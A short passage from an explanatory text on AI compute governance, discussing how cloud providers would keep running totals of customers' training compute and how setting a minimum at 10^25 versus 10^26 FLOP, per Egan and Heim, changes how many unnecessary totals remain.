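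Providers would still keep a permanent running total for each customer above the minimum, including many that never train a large model. A drug company running simulations on 1,000 H100s would have a total if the minimum were set for the EU's threshold of 10^25, but not if it were set for 10^26. Egan and Heim expected most customers to use either far less computing than the threshold or far more. If they were right, a minimum would remove nearly all the unnecessary totals at 10^26, but it would leave many more at 10^25, where a few hundred chips are enough to exceed the minimum.
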